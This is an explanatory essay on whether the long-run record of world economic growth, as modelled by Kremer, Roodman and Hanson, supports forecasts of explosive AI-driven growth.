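# How reliable is the long-run record of economic growth as a guide to AI-driven growth?

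## The growth record and why AI forecasters use it

Economists measure the size of the world economy by gross world product (GWP), which is the total value of the goods and services the world produces in a year, adjusted for inflation. It equals population multiplied by average income, so growth in either can raise it. Since 1900 GWP has grown by about 3% a year, doubling every 20 to 30 years. Ten thousand years ago a doubling took something like 3,000 years, according to estimates used in *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth* (Davidson 2021). Some forecasters of artificial intelligence (AI) take this history as a sign that growth could speed up again, and by a great deal, once machines can do most human work. How far the history supports them depends on the shape of the past acceleration and how reliable the estimates of it are.

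The growth rate is the percentage by which a quantity rises in a year. The doubling time is the number of years the quantity takes to double at its current growth rate. For slow growth, the doubling time is roughly 70 divided by the percentage, so a quantity growing at 3% a year doubles in about 23 years, and one growing at 0.1% doubles in about 700. Growth is exponential when the percentage rate stays constant, so that every doubling takes the same time, as with a bank deposit at fixed interest. Growth is hyperbolic when the percentage rate rises as a power of the quantity's size, so that each doubling takes less time than the one before.

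### The record in outline

One series recurs throughout the AI debate. David Roodman assembled it for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation since renamed Coefficient Giving. The figures below are rounded from Roodman (2020), *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, and are in international dollars at 1990 prices. Our World in Data's *Global GDP over the long run* describes an international dollar as a hypothetical currency unit that should buy the same quantity and quality of goods in any country and any year.

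| Date | People | Income per person | GWP | Average doubling time of GWP since the previous date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 BCE | 4 million | $400 | $1.6 billion | |
| 1 CE | 170 million | $470 | $78 billion | 1,800 years |
| 1500 | 440 million | $630 | $270 billion | 830 years |
| 1820 | 1.0 billion | $710 | $740 billion | 220 years |
| 1950 | 2.5 billion | $2,100 | $5.3 trillion | 46 years |
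| 2019 | 7.6 billion | $9,700 | $74 trillion | 18 years |

On these figures, GWP doubled about nine times in the nearly twelve thousand years before 1820, and between six and seven times in the two centuries after. Growth sometimes slowed for long periods. In the full series, GWP doubled roughly every 950 years between 5000 BCE and 1 CE, but rose by only about half in the next thousand years. Davidson tentatively links this slowdown to the decline of the Roman Empire.

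A constant growth rate cannot describe this history. *Historical economic growth trends*, by the research group AI Impacts, uses an older series by the economist Bradford DeLong and reports growth rates that range over five orders of magnitude. Everyone in the debate accepts that the economy now grows far faster than it did in the Stone Age, but they disagree about how growth changed in between.

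### Why early output mostly tracks population

For most of this span, the GWP figures reflect little besides population size. Between 10,000 BCE and 1820, population rose about 260-fold, while income per person rose by less than 80%. Even this income comparison rests on an assumption, because the $400 for 10,000 BCE is a bare-subsistence figure that Roodman took from the economic historian Angus Maddison. After 1820, population rose about sevenfold and income per person rose almost fourteenfold.

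The usual explanation for the long flat stretch goes back to the English economist Thomas Malthus. In a Malthusian economy, population growth absorbs any extra output, so income per person stays near subsistence. Suppose the farmers of a valley learn to grow a fifth more grain. At first everyone eats better. But better-fed families lose fewer children, so the population grows until it is also about a fifth larger and each person's share of the grain is back to about where it began. The mechanism also works in reverse. Historians think average income in Europe rose after the Black Death, when fewer people shared the land.

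So in a Malthusian economy, better technology leads to a larger population. A scholar who knows the population at some date can therefore roughly estimate total output, and Roodman (2020), in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, notes that this simplifies the estimation of GWP for most of history. The economist Michael Kremer went further in 1993 by mostly holding income per person fixed and testing a theory of economic growth on population figures alone. But with this approach, any error in an ancient population estimate produces an error of the same proportion in ancient GWP.

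The Malthusian link no longer holds. Around 1880, people in the richer countries began having fewer children even as their incomes rose, which demographers call the demographic transition. New techniques then raised incomes instead of population.

### The growth equation

A single equation covers both exponential and hyperbolic growth:

dy/dt = s·y^(1+B)

Here y is the size of the economy, dy/dt is how much it grows per year, s is a constant that sets the general pace, and B is the scale exponent. Dividing both sides by y gives the growth rate, s·y^B. If B is 0, the growth rate is s at every size, and growth is exponential. If B is 1, the rate is proportional to size, so an economy twice as large grows at twice the percentage rate. If B is between 0 and 1, the rate still rises with size, but less than proportionally. At 0.55, Roodman's preferred estimate for GWP since 10,000 BCE, doubling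 the economy raises its growth rate by about 46%.

A positive B implies that people affect each other's productivity, for instance by copying each other's inventions, because joining two equal economies then makes the whole grow faster than either did alone. The physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues, who fitted an equation of this form to world population in 1960, pointed out that exponential growth requires no contact between people. If two populations each grow at 1% a year, their combined population also grows at 1%.

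Under the equation, each doubling in the economy's size multiplies the growth rate by 2^B, and so divides the time for the following doubling by 2^B. If one doubling takes 20 years, for example, the next takes 20/2^B years.

| Scale exponent | Length of the next five doublings, in years | Time for all future doublings together |
|---|---|---|
| B = 0 | 20, 20, 20, 20, 20 | no limit |
| B = 0.55 | 20, 13.7, 9.3, 6.4, 4.4 | 63 years |
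| B = 1 | 20, 10, 5, 2.5, 1.25 | 40 years |

With B = 1, the doubling time halves at every doubling. If the current doubling time is 20, the sum 20 + 10 + 5 + 2.5 + … never passes 40, so infinitely many doublings fit into twice the current doubling time. With B = 0.55, each doubling takes about 68% as long as the one before, and the sum is about 3.2 times the current doubling time. In general, the sum is the current doubling time divided by (1 − 2^(−B)). With B = 0, the doubling time stays constant, so there is no end date.

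The time left also equals 1 divided by the product of B and the current growth rate, which is quicker to calculate. An economy with B = 0.5 that grows at 1% a year has 1/(0.5 × 0.01) = 200 years left. AI Impacts also reached 200 years for an economy growing at 1% on the historical trend.

The explosion date is the date at which the curve becomes infinite. For a long time before it, hyperbolic and exponential growth can look much alike. In the example, after 40 years the economy with B = 0.55 is about 6 times its starting size and the exponential one is about 4 times. After 60 years, they are about 240 and 8 times their starting size. A modest difference in B, or in the initial growth rate, therefore affects a forecast greatly but the fit to earlier data rather little.

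No real economy can become infinite, and the people who fit these curves know it. Von Foerster and his colleagues calculated, evidently half-jokingly, that world population would reach infinity on Friday 13 November 2026. That date has passed, and population growth had already peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968. Roodman's curves for GWP also run to infinity, but he takes them as a sign of direction: if the old pattern continued, output would become very large before something not in the equation limited it.

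### How the record enters AI forecasting

The usual expectation is that the world economy will keep growing at about 3% a year or slow down. This rests on solid recent evidence. In the countries with the most advanced technology, income per person has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years, with no sign of speeding up. *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson 2021) cites a survey in which every expert thought it 90% likely that income per person would grow by less than 5% a year on average until 2100. The survey gave respondents growth rates only for 1900–2000 and did not mention the possibility of advanced AI. If this expectation were reliable, it would count heavily against any forecast that AI will transform the economy this century.

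Forecasters use the long-run record to weaken that presumption. In the series above, growth took thousands of years to rise from 0.03% a year to 0.3%, but only a few hundred to rise from 0.3% to 3%. A naive extension of this pattern, which Davidson makes for the sake of argument, puts 30% growth a few decades away. Roodman describes the exercise as taking an outside view, a forecast based on the statistics of past cases rather than the details of the present one. A forecaster taking an inside view would start from today's slowing population growth and the shrinking number of poor countries with room to catch up, and arrive at 2.5% a year or less.

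Most of these writers do not rely on the extrapolation. Davidson draws the weaker lesson that growth has risen greatly before and that, without a firm understanding of why, it would be strange to rule out another rise. In the Cold Takes post *A note on historical economic growth*, Holden Karnofsky uses the record similarly, to argue against the idea that predictions of transformative AI carry a very high burden of proof because they would break a pattern of constant growth. Karnofsky argues that past jumps in growth are enough for this purpose, even if growth never followed a smooth accelerating curve, though the case would then be somewhat weaker.

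Forecasters also use the record as evidence for a mechanism. On one prominent account, growth sped up for thousands of years because of a feedback loop: more people had more ideas, the ideas raised output, and the output fed more people. The demographic transition broke the loop, since extra output no longer led to more people, and growth in the leading economies settled at a steady rate. AI could restore the loop if AI systems can do the work of people, including research, because society could then invest extra output in building more systems, which would produce more ideas. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) make the same point about labour in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, where investment could increase the supply of labour as it does the supply of machinery. They find the argument persuasive even if the feedback loop turns out to be a poor account of economic history. The record therefore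 strengthens the case for AI-driven growth but is not the only support for it.

In this literature, explosive growth means that gross world product (GWP) grows by about 30% a year or more, roughly ten times the recent rate. Erdil and Besiroglu's more exact definition requires GWP in a given year to exceed 130% of its highest value in any earlier year. This excludes rebounds, such as when an economy loses half its output in a disaster and recovers it the year after. At 30% a year, GWP doubles in a little over two and a half years. Davidson illustrates the pace with the electrification of British and American factories and homes, which lasted from about 1880 to 1950 and would have taken seven years at ten times the speed.

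AI takeoff is a rapid rise in AI's capabilities and effects. The effect most relevant to a comparison with history is the growth of world output. Takeoff need not happen everywhere at once. In a comment on Garfinkel (2020), *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano sketched one possible course, in which an automated part of the economy doubles every one to two years. Once that part made up a tenth of the economy, it would add about five percentage points to annual growth, and a year or two later about ten.

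Whether history gives any reason to expect such a thing depends on which of three views of the record is right. The first is that growth accelerated continuously as the economy got larger, as the equation with B above 0 describes, and that the agricultural and industrial revolutions were small fluctuations around this trend. The second is that growth rose either in a few distinct jumps between growth modes (long periods of roughly constant exponential growth, such as the farming era) or in a single transition around the industrial revolution. That transition would have changed how growth works over a few centuries, and need not have continued any earlier trend. The third is that the early record is too poor to tell. Garfinkel reviewed the available datasets, found most of the premodern ones extremely unreliable, and concluded that we are "in a state of significant ignorance about pre-modern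 growth rates".

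## The case that growth accelerated continuously with scale

On the first view, a single feedback loop between people, ideas and output made growth speed up for thousands of years. Farming and factories came out of this loop but did not change how it worked. The case rests on an economic theory that predicts the acceleration and on two attempts to match the theory to the record, by Kremer (1993) in *Population Growth and Technological Change* and by Roodman (2020).

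### Why more people produce more ideas

Most inputs to production are rival, meaning that one person's use of them leaves less for others. Two farmers cannot plough different fields with the same ox at the same time. An idea, such as the design of the plough, is nonrival, because every farmer in the world can use it at once. Thomas Jefferson, in a passage Roodman quotes, compared an idea to a candle, which can light another without growing dimmer. The economist Paul Romer made nonrivalry central to growth theory in 1990.

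Because ideas are nonrival, each person can benefit from more of them when the population is larger. Suppose one person in a million makes a useful discovery in their lifetime. A world of 4 million people then gets four discoveries per generation, while a world of 400 million gets 400, even if its people are no cleverer, and all of them can use every discovery. The economist Simon Kuznets made a similar argument in 1960, and added that individuals in large populations may also be more inventive, since they exchange ideas more and can specialise.

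Populous countries are not generally richer than small ones. Kremer argues that this is consistent with his argument because ideas cross borders. Belgium had fewer people than Zaire (now the Democratic Republic of the Congo), but Belgians had access to technologies from at least as many inventors. Belgium was rich because its education and institutions let its people use them. On this account, a region's own population should determine its technology only if the region is isolated.

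### Kremer's model

Kremer's model has three parts. The first relates output to people and technology:

Y = A·p^α

Y is output, A is the level of technology, p is population, and α is a number between 0 and 1. The full equation also includes land, which Kremer sets to 1 because its quantity is fixed. Because α is below 1, doubling the population on the same land less than doubles output. Income per person, Y/p = A·p^(α−1), therefore falls as population grows unless technology improves.

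The second part is the Malthusian link, by which population adjusts until income is back at a subsistence level, ȳ. In the simple version the adjustment is instant, so income always equals ȳ. Setting A·p^(α−1) equal to ȳ and solving for population gives:

p = (A/ȳ)^(1/(1−α))

Each level of technology therefore supports one particular population. Kremer takes one third as a generous estimate of land's share of output, 1−α. Population is then proportional to the cube of technology, so a 1% improvement in technology supports about 3% more people. Population grows by more than technology does because the extra people also work the land.

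The third part concerns ideas. Each person has the same chance of inventing something however many others there are, and each invention raises technology by a given percentage. The growth rate of technology is then proportional to population:

growth rate of A = g·p

Here g is the research productivity of one person. Combining the parts takes one more step. Since population is technology raised to the power 1/(1−α), its growth rate is 1/(1−α) times the growth rate of technology. Substituting g·p for the latter gives:

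growth rate of p = [g/(1−α)]·p

This is the growth equation with a scale exponent (B) of 1. The acceleration comes entirely from the third part. If technology instead improved at a steady rate, the first two parts would produce only exponential population growth.

Kremer assumed the Malthusian part of his model without testing it. *Dynamics and Stagnation in the Malthusian Epoch* (Ashraf and Galor, 2011) tested it for the years 1 to 1500 CE. The paper compared the territories of modern countries, using the time since people there took up farming as a proxy for the level of technology. Across 147 countries, a 1% longer history of farming was associated with about 1.1% higher population density in 1500, after controlling for land quality, latitude and access to water. The effects on income per person were about a tenth as large and statistically indistinguishable from zero, so better technology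 had apparently increased population without raising income per person. The test is not independent of the long-run record, because Ashraf and Galor took their population figures from the atlas that Kremer also used, and their incomes from Angus Maddison, whose estimates for this period cover far fewer countries.

The model also explains why the process ends. In Kremer's fuller version, population takes time to respond to better technology because people can have only so many children. As technology keeps accelerating, population growth eventually falls behind, so income per person rises and brings on the demographic transition. Kremer took this last link from evidence about modern families and did not derive it. With that link, one theory accounts for both the long acceleration of population growth and its later slowdown.

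### When ideas get harder to find

World population doubled between 1950 and 1990. If the growth rate of technology were proportional to population, productivity growth should have doubled too, but it held steady or fell. The economist Charles Jones concluded that Kremer's assumption about ideas was too generous, and proposed a more general one:

growth rate of A = g·p / A^(1−φ)

Kremer assumes that φ is 1. If φ is below 1, each advance makes the next percentage gain harder to achieve. When φ is 0, for instance, a discovery adds a fixed amount to technology instead of a fixed percentage, so each discovery is a smaller percentage gain as technology improves.

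Combining this with the Malthusian part gives a scale exponent of B = 1 − (1−α)(1−φ). Ideas getting harder to find lowers B only modestly, because in a Malthusian economy each advance also increases the number of people looking for the next one. The table gives B for two values of land's share. The lower value is Kremer's example for a version of the model that includes capital such as tools and buildings.

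| How hard ideas get | B if land's share is 1/3 | B if land's share is 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| φ = 1 (no harder) | 1 | 1 |
| φ = 0 | 0.67 | 0.90 |
| φ = −2.1 | −0.03 | 0.69 |

The value in the last row comes from Nicholas Bloom and colleagues' study of American research between 1930 and 2015, which Roodman cites. If ideas had always become harder to find that quickly, growth would have accelerated with the smaller land share but not with the larger one. Nobody can measure φ for the Bronze Age, so we can't conclude from the theory alone that growth accelerated.

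In Jones's equation, once population stops responding to output and grows at a steady rate n, technology settles into steady growth at n/(1−φ). With φ at 0.5 and population growing by 1% a year, technology improves by 2% a year. If the number of researchers stops growing, the growth rate of technology falls towards zero. Ord (2026) restates the equation in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* and notes that it rules out even exponential growth when population is constant. The same assumption about ideas can therefore produce hyperbolic growth before the demographic transition and exponential growth after it, so defenders of this view need not regard the modern record as a refutation.

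However, to match both B = 1 in the past and steady growth today, Kremer needed φ = 0.4 and research output that rises with population to the power 1.2, so each person would have to be somewhat more inventive in a larger population. Kuznets thought so, but Ord says the usual assumption is that each person is less inventive, because researchers working at the same time duplicate one another's efforts. A lower B removes the need for Kremer's assumption.

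Kremer also considered the possibility that technology accelerated by itself and population merely followed. Without any contribution from the number of people, φ would have to be about 4 to reproduce the historical pattern, and a doubling of technology would then multiply its growth rate by eight. Technology roughly doubled after the Second World War, but its growth rate did not rise in this way. Kremer found a theory in which research requires people more plausible than one in which φ was 4 until recently and then dropped below 1.

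### The test on world population

Kremer tested the prediction on estimates of world population from one million BCE to 1990, which yield 37 growth rates. Population growth was about half a percentage point per year faster for each additional billion people. The fitted line passes close to zero growth at zero population, as proportionality requires, so it implies growth of about 0.5% a year at one billion people. The actual rate was 0.58% in the first half of the nineteenth century, when population was near a billion. Three other sets of population estimates gave a similar positive relationship.

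Kremer then estimated the exponent from the data instead of fixing it at 1. The standard error beside each estimate shows how much that estimate would typically vary by chance alone.

| Growth rates included | Weighting | Estimate of B | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | Longer intervals count more | 1.03 | 0.08 |
| Without the last two | Longer intervals count more | 1.22 | 0.11 |
| All | Equal | 1.43 | 0.12 |
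| Without the last two | Equal | 0.91 | 0.10 |

The last two growth rates may already reflect falling birth rates, which is the reason for leaving them out. Kremer preferred the weighted estimates because good and bad luck tend to cancel out over a long interval. The usual summary that B is about 1.0 to 1.2 comes from these estimates. But the four estimates differ more than expected from their standard errors, and Kremer advised taking them "with a grain of salt".

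The ancient figures are rough. Kremer pointed out that random errors would hide the relationship between larger populations and faster growth rather than create it. If an estimate for some date is too low, growth after that date looks too fast, so small populations appear to grow quickly, the opposite of the prediction. Systematic errors are more worrying, since a scholar who used a theory to fill gaps could build it into the data. Kremer judged that the main source's compilers had a different theory, that population jumps after a great invention and then levels off.

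On Kremer's figures, population growth was speeding up long before the industrial revolution, so the result does not come from that period alone. Population grew by less than 0.001% a year between 200,000 and 10,000 BCE, by 0.037% a year from then to 1 CE, and by 0.073% a year from 1 CE to 1600. Kremer thought this counted against theories in which the economy either stagnates or grows steadily, because they imply that the wheel, the plough and the compass were invented during an age of stagnation.

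However, growth sped up much less before 1600 than proportionality implies. Population took 10,000 years to rise from 4 million to 170 million. If the growth rate had been proportional to population throughout (an exponent, B, of 1), the further rise to 545 million would have taken about 170 years, but it took 1,600. An exponent of 0.5 would have allowed about 800 years. Kremer attributed the slow periods to shocks, among them the Black Death, which killed a third of Europe's people, and the Mongol conquests, during which China's population fell from 115 million to 86 million. These shocks were real, but if they have to explain so much of the slow growth over 1,600 years, the pre-industrial data do not establish that B is near 1, and that estimate depends heavily on data from the last two centuries.

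### Regions cut off after the last ice age

The world as a whole has only one history against which to test the theory. Kremer partly got around this by comparing regions that lost nearly all contact with one another around 10,000 BCE, when melting ice raised the seas and flooded the land bridges between them. If the regions began with similar technology and population densities, the largest had the most people and so should have advanced fastest.

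In 1500, just after Europeans reached the Americas, the larger regions had the more advanced technology. The Old World (Europe, Asia and Africa) was the most advanced, followed by the Americas, which had farming, cities and elaborate calendars. Australia's people were hunter-gatherers. So were Tasmania's, but they lacked several mainland tools, such as the boomerang and the spear-thrower. Flinders Island is far smaller, at about 680 square kilometres, and its last inhabitants died out some 4,000 years after the sea cut the island off.

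Kremer also calculated the population densities that the simple model implies for 1500. In the model, all regions start at 0.031 people per square kilometre, and he chose research productivity so that the Old World density matched the actual figure.

| Region | Land (million km²) | People around 1500 | Actual density per km² | Density in the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84 | 407 million | 4.85 | 4.85 (set to match) |
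| Americas | 38 | 14 million | 0.36 | 0.056 |
| Australia | 7.7 | 200,000 | 0.026 | 0.034 |
| Tasmania | 0.068 | 1,200–5,000 | 0.018–0.074 | 0.031 |

Australia has over 100 times Tasmania's land but a similar population density, while the Old World has 11 times Australia's land and over 150 times its density. The model reproduces this pattern because, under hyperbolic growth, small populations barely grow for millennia while a large one grows ever faster. But in the model, the density of the Americas is less than a sixth of the actual figure. The model also needs research productivity more than six times as high as the regressions on world population imply. Kremer could narrow both gaps by assuming a larger population in 10,000 BCE and drawing the regions differently.

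If size had no bearing on technology, four regions would fall in this order by chance one time in 24, or one time in 120 with Flinders Island included. That is fairly good evidence against chance for so few cases, but large regions may have led for some other reason. Ashraf and Galor, following the geographer Jared Diamond, trace early farming to the wild plants and animals suitable for domestication in each region. If Eurasia led because of wheat and cattle, the ranking would look the same even if population had no effect on invention.

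Researchers have since looked for the effect in smaller societies. Among 40 farming and herding groups, Collard, Ruttle and colleagues (2013), in *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies*, found that larger populations had more tools and more complex ones. Results for hunter-gatherers are less favourable, and *Modelling effects of inter-group contact on links between population size* notes that the hypothesis may work better for farmers and herders. It describes the hypothesis as highly debated, with findings on both sides.

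Kremer's interpretation of the Tasmanian evidence is disputed. He treated the loss of bone tools there as a sign that a small population can forget technology. *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution* cites a review of the archaeology which found that, although simple bone tools disappeared, Tasmanians went on to make more complex things, including clothes and canoes. The paper also reports an experiment in which participants made paper planes after learning from earlier participants. Those who learned from one predecessor made planes that flew further over successive generations, while those who learned from two or four made no progress, perhaps because they had too much to remember. A short experiment with paper planes is a poor model of ten thousand years of farming. Still, the evidence for the mechanism is strongest for farming societies, and two of Kremer's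 four regions had no farming.

### Roodman's model with random shocks

Kremer's regressions model growth in each interval as the amount predicted by population size, plus a separate random error. Roodman objected that this is inconsistent with the theory, because if growth depends on size, a plague or a lucky invention changes the size of the economy and therefore all later growth.

If two economies with B = 0.55 are both growing by 0.1% a year and one suddenly loses a fifth of its output, under exponential growth it would stay a fifth smaller than the other forever. Under hyperbolic growth, its growth rate also falls, to about 0.088%, and its explosion date moves back by about 240 years. By the time the undamaged economy is 240 years from its own explosion date, the damaged one is only 28% as large. Small early shocks produce a very wide range of later outcomes, including some extremely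 large ones, and a method that adds a simple error term to each interval will understate that range.

Roodman therefore applied a branch of mathematics, stochastic calculus, that financial economists use to model share prices. It lets shocks arrive continuously and feed into everything afterwards. The model for GWP, here written Y, is:

dY = (s·Y^(1+B) + δ·Y)·dt + σ·Y^(1+B/2)·dW

The left side is the change in GWP over a very short time, dt. The first term on the right is the predictable part of that change, and the second is the random part. dW is a random draw that is as likely to be positive as negative and does not depend on earlier draws. The model has four parameters:

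- s sets how strongly output feeds back into further growth, through investment in people, equipment and ideas.
- B is the scale exponent, as before.
- δ is a constant rate of gain or loss that does not depend on the economy's size. A negative value represents depreciation, as when buildings decay or people forget skills.
- σ sets the size of the random shocks.

If δ and σ are both zero, the equation reduces to the simple growth equation. B also appears in the random part, so shocks to the percentage growth rate get larger as the economy grows, by about a fifth per doubling when B is 0.55. Roodman chose this form because the equation can then be solved exactly, but he acknowledges that it may misstate how random history has been.

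Roodman fitted the model by finding the parameter values that make each GWP figure most probable, given the one before. The method works even though the gaps between figures range from 5,000 years at the start of the series to nine at the end. In simulated histories where the true B was known, its estimates of B were spread less than half as widely as those from Kremer's method. This comparison favours Roodman's method because the same model generated the histories.

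Roodman's preferred estimate of B for 10,000 BCE to 2019 is 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. This is well below Kremer's figures. Using output instead of population doesn't explain the gap, because Roodman's method gives a B for population of about half Kremer's 1.03. Roodman only mildly prefers the 0.55 estimate, which uses one figure per decade after 1950. With annual figures, the estimate drops to 0.43.

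In the fitted model, starting from GWP in 2019, the median explosion date is 2047, with a standard error of eight years. Under the model, the probability that the economy never explodes is about 1 in 10^69. That figure holds only if the equation is correct, so it doesn't measure how confident anyone should be that the economy will explode. Roodman posted the paper on the preprint server arXiv in May 2026, but it dates from June 2020 and doesn't account for anything later than that.

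The date is also earlier than recent growth would suggest. With B at 0.55, an economy 28 years from an explosion would already be growing by about 6.5% a year. GWP doubled between 2000 and 2019, so it grew by less than 4% a year. At that rate, the same exponent would put the explosion about 50 years after 2019, not 28. The 2047 estimate thus assumes that the economy has fallen behind its long-run curve and will quickly return to it.

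Roodman used the model with its fitted parameters to generate twenty alternative histories starting in 10,000 BCE. Growth exploded by 3000 BCE in one of them, but had not done so by 5000 CE in others. The model suggests that acceleration was to be expected, but that chance could easily have changed its timing by thousands of years.

### Steady growth as an assumption

Roodman argues that acceleration is the normal state of an economy and that steady growth needs explaining, the reverse of how economists usually see it. In the standard growth model, which Robert Solow and Trevor Swan developed in the 1950s, production uses labour, capital and technology. People reinvest part of their output in capital, but labour and technology grow at fixed rates set from outside the model, so the economy settles into steady growth too. Solow left technology outside the model partly out of modesty, since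 nobody had a good theory of where it came from.

Roodman asked what happens if output feeds back into every input, including technology. In a simple example, an economy starts with one unit each of labour, capital, education and technology, and produces one unit of output. Over a generation, people invest enough to add one unit to each input, so all of them double. Doubling labour, capital and education doubles output, and doubling technology doubles it again, to 4. In the next generation, investment is four times as large, so each input rises from 2 to 6 and output reaches 6 × 6 = 36. One generation later, output is 42 × 42 = 1,764. If technology had stayed at one unit throughout, output would have gone 1, 2, 4, 8, which is ordinary exponential growth.

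Roodman shows that in the general version of the model, when every input depends on output, constant positive growth almost never occurs. The economy either shrinks towards nothing or explodes, and explosion is the usual result for plausible parameter values. This holds even if ideas get harder to find, as long as the difficulty does not rise very fast. With Roodman's illustrative values, the measure of how advances affect later research would have to fall below −9 to remove the instability, and American data since 1930 suggest it is about −3.

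If growth accelerates with scale, the steadiness of modern growth looks puzzling. Income per person in the United States has grown by about 1.7% a year since 1820. Jones explains this by arguing that steady population growth produces steady growth in ideas. But American population growth fell from 2.9% a year in the 1820s to 0.7% in the 2010s, and income growth did not fall with it. Roodman concludes that the last two centuries could be a temporary pause in a longer acceleration.

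The mathematics does not fully support that conclusion. The result holds for a family of models in which people invest fixed shares of output and population responds to output. The second condition stopped holding with the demographic transition. Jones's equation also gives steady growth for any φ below 1 once population growth is steady, so steady growth does not require a lucky choice of parameters. Roodman does establish that economists have no theory that makes constant growth inevitable, and that a forecast of 3% a year forever needs justification as much as a forecast of acceleration does.

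Growth can also accelerate without reaching an explosion date. The growth equation implies such a date whenever B is above 0, but only because of its mathematical form. Kremer's model adapts an earlier one by the demographer Ronald Lee, in which growth also speeds up as population and technology increase, but output never becomes infinite. Ord gives a simple example of such a rule, in which the growth rate is proportional to the logarithm of the economy's size. Each tenfold increase in size then adds a fixed amount to the growth rate, whereas the usual equation would multiply the rate. Growth becomes faster than any exponential, but output is still finite at every date. Ord argues that economists tend to overlook this possibility because their standard equation excludes it. A finding that growth has risen with scale is therefore better evidence that growth could rise again than that it would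 explode in 2047 or on any other date.

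## The case that growth rose in a few distinct jumps

The world economy may have grown at a steady rate for thousands of years, jumped to a much faster steady rate, and stayed there until the next jump. A comparison of a few widely spaced dates would still show faster growth when the economy was larger, even though growth had not accelerated continuously.

The economist Robin Hanson describes history as a sequence of growth modes, each over a hundred times faster than the one before, and extrapolates to another. Many economic historians instead see the industrial revolution as a one-off transition with causes specific to Britain and its neighbours, and on that view there is no particular reason to expect a repeat.

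### Hanson's growth modes

*Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson 1998) starts from DeLong's estimates of gross world product. It replaces the oldest estimates, which relied on one author's speculations from 1960, with newer population estimates that draw on genetic evidence. The resulting series runs from two million BCE to 2000. The figures below come from the paper's May 2000 revision.

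Hanson first modelled GWP as a sum of exponential terms, in effect treating each growth mode as a separate sector with its own constant growth rate. The total can jump to a faster rate even though each sector's rate stays the same. Suppose farming produces 1,000 units and doubles every 900 years, while industry produces 1 unit and doubles every 15. At first, the whole economy grows by about 0.08% a year. After 75 years, industry has grown 32-fold but is still only 3% of the total, and growth is about 0.2%. After 150 years, industry is nearly half the economy and growth exceeds 2%. After 225 years, growth is about 4.5%, close to industry's own rate.

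There is some evidence that sectors grew fast while they were still small. Farming populations seem to have grown exponentially for several thousand years before farming made up most of the economy. The number of scientific journals has doubled about every 15 years since 1750, when gross world product still took about a century to double.

The plain sum needed a fourth term, with a doubling time of 58 years, that corresponded to no recognisable kind of economy. It seemed to be there only to make the industrial revolution gradual enough. Hanson therefore preferred a formula in which each transition can be sharp or gradual:

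C = (x^a + y^a)^(1/a)

Here x is the old mode, y is the new one, and a is a number chosen to fit the data. If a is 1, the formula is a plain sum. A higher value makes the switch more abrupt, and a value near 0 makes it very slow. Economists call this a constant elasticity of substitution (CES) function and often use it to describe how easily one input, such as machinery, can replace another, such as labour. Hanson interprets a high value as a sign that the new mode replaced the old one, and a low value as a sign that the two complemented each other.

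| Mode | Doubling time | When it became dominant | Speed relative to the previous mode | Growth in GWP due to the mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animal brain size | 34 million years | 550 million BCE | | not comparable |
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BCE | 150 times | 480-fold |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BCE | 250 times | 190-fold |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 CE | 140 times | over 590-fold |

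The first row tracks the growth of animal brains rather than of an economy. The largest brains have doubled in size about every 34 million years since the Cambrian period, when animals first became common in the fossil record. Hanson included this trend because an economy of human-like creatures could not begin until brains of human size had evolved.

For the switch from hunting to farming, the fitted value of a is 2.4, which makes sense if the two competed for the same land and labour. For the switch to industry it is only 0.094, which fits the way better farming freed workers for factories and factories supplied better farm equipment. With these values, growth takes about 2,400 years to go from a tenth to nine tenths of the way between the hunting rate and the farming rate, which is less than three doublings of the farming economy. The same part of the industrial transition takes about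 430 years, or nearly 70 doublings of the industrial economy. Hanson's "jump" to industry is therefore still under way, and would not be nine tenths complete until after 2200.

This is a problem for the preferred model, because a doubling time of 6.3 years means growth of over 11% a year, which the world economy has never approached. At the midpoint of the transition, in 2020, the formula gives growth halfway between the farming and industrial rates, or about 5.7% a year. Actual growth between 2000 and 2019 was below 4% a year.

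### Projecting the next mode

Hanson then estimated how fast the economy would grow if another transition resembled the earlier ones. Dividing the industrial doubling time of 6.3 years by each of the three past speed-ups gives a new doubling time of 1.3, 2.1 or 2.3 weeks. He called this a "remarkably precise estimate of an amazingly fast growth rate". If such a mode first had a noticeable effect in 2041, by 2047 the economy would have grown by a larger factor than in the previous two million years.

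The new mode's arrival date is less certain. If each mode ends after GWP has grown by a similar factor, the new mode should have arrived in 1976 or 1996. Hanson could also count how many times each mode's own term doubled while it was dominant, which gives 2067 or 2075. Using brain growth as the precedent gives 2072 or 2120, depending on the method.

The close agreement between the three doubling times comes partly from the choice of formula. The plain sum of exponentials, which fits the data almost as well as the CES model, splits the industrial revolution into two smaller jumps of about 15-fold and 4-fold. The next doubling time could then be anywhere from about three weeks to four years. Hanson also fitted both models to data from before 1900. The plain sum predicted that GWP would grow 35-fold during the twentieth century, close to the actual 37-fold. The CES model predicted only 22-fold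 growth because it put the midpoint of the industrial transition in 2060, though its industrial doubling time was nearly the same as with the full data.

The projection also changed between versions. Hanson (1998), in *Long-Run Growth Trends*, a message sent three months before the paper's first version, expected a doubling time of between one month and four years. A table from another early version, preserved in the mailing-list message *Re: Singulatarian in Spite of Myself?*, gives hunting a doubling time of 130,000 years instead of 224,000 and puts a slower mode before it. Growth sped up only about tenfold between those two modes. The same speed-up from industry would produce a doubling time of seven months rather than two weeks. In the abstract of a later version, Hanson wrote that the pattern "weakly suggests" a doubling time measured in days.

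Even if the three speed-ups in the table are exactly right, they are only a weak guide to the size of the next one. If every speed-up comes from the same probability distribution, as Hanson assumes, the next one is equally likely to rank first, second, third or fourth in size among the four. It therefore has a one in two chance of falling outside the range of the earlier three, and the data give little indication of how far outside. Without the brain-size trend, only two speed-ups remain, and the chance rises to two in three.

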